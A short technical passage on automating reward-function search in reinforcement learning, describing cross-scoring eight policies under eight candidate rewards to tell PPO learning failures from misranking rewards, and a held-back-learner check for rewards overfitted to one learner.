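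Automation does make better tests practical. After each round, a program could score all eight policies under all eight rewards, which takes 64 evaluations and no further training. Suppose the policy trained on reward A presses the button and the policy trained on reward H doesn't. If A's policy also earns more of reward H than H's own policy does, PPO failed to learn H, and it is worth training on H again. If it earns less, H ranks these two policies wrongly and is a better candidate for editing. *Bird's-Eye View* also describes LaRes, a method that already does part of this calculation. It recalculates the rewards of shared experience under every candidate so that all of its agents can learn from it.

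The final check also adds only ten runs to the 40 the search has already used. It trains one held-back learner with the first-round winner and with the final winner, using five new seeds for each. If the final winner beats the first-round winner only with the original learner, the last four rounds fitted the reward to that learner.
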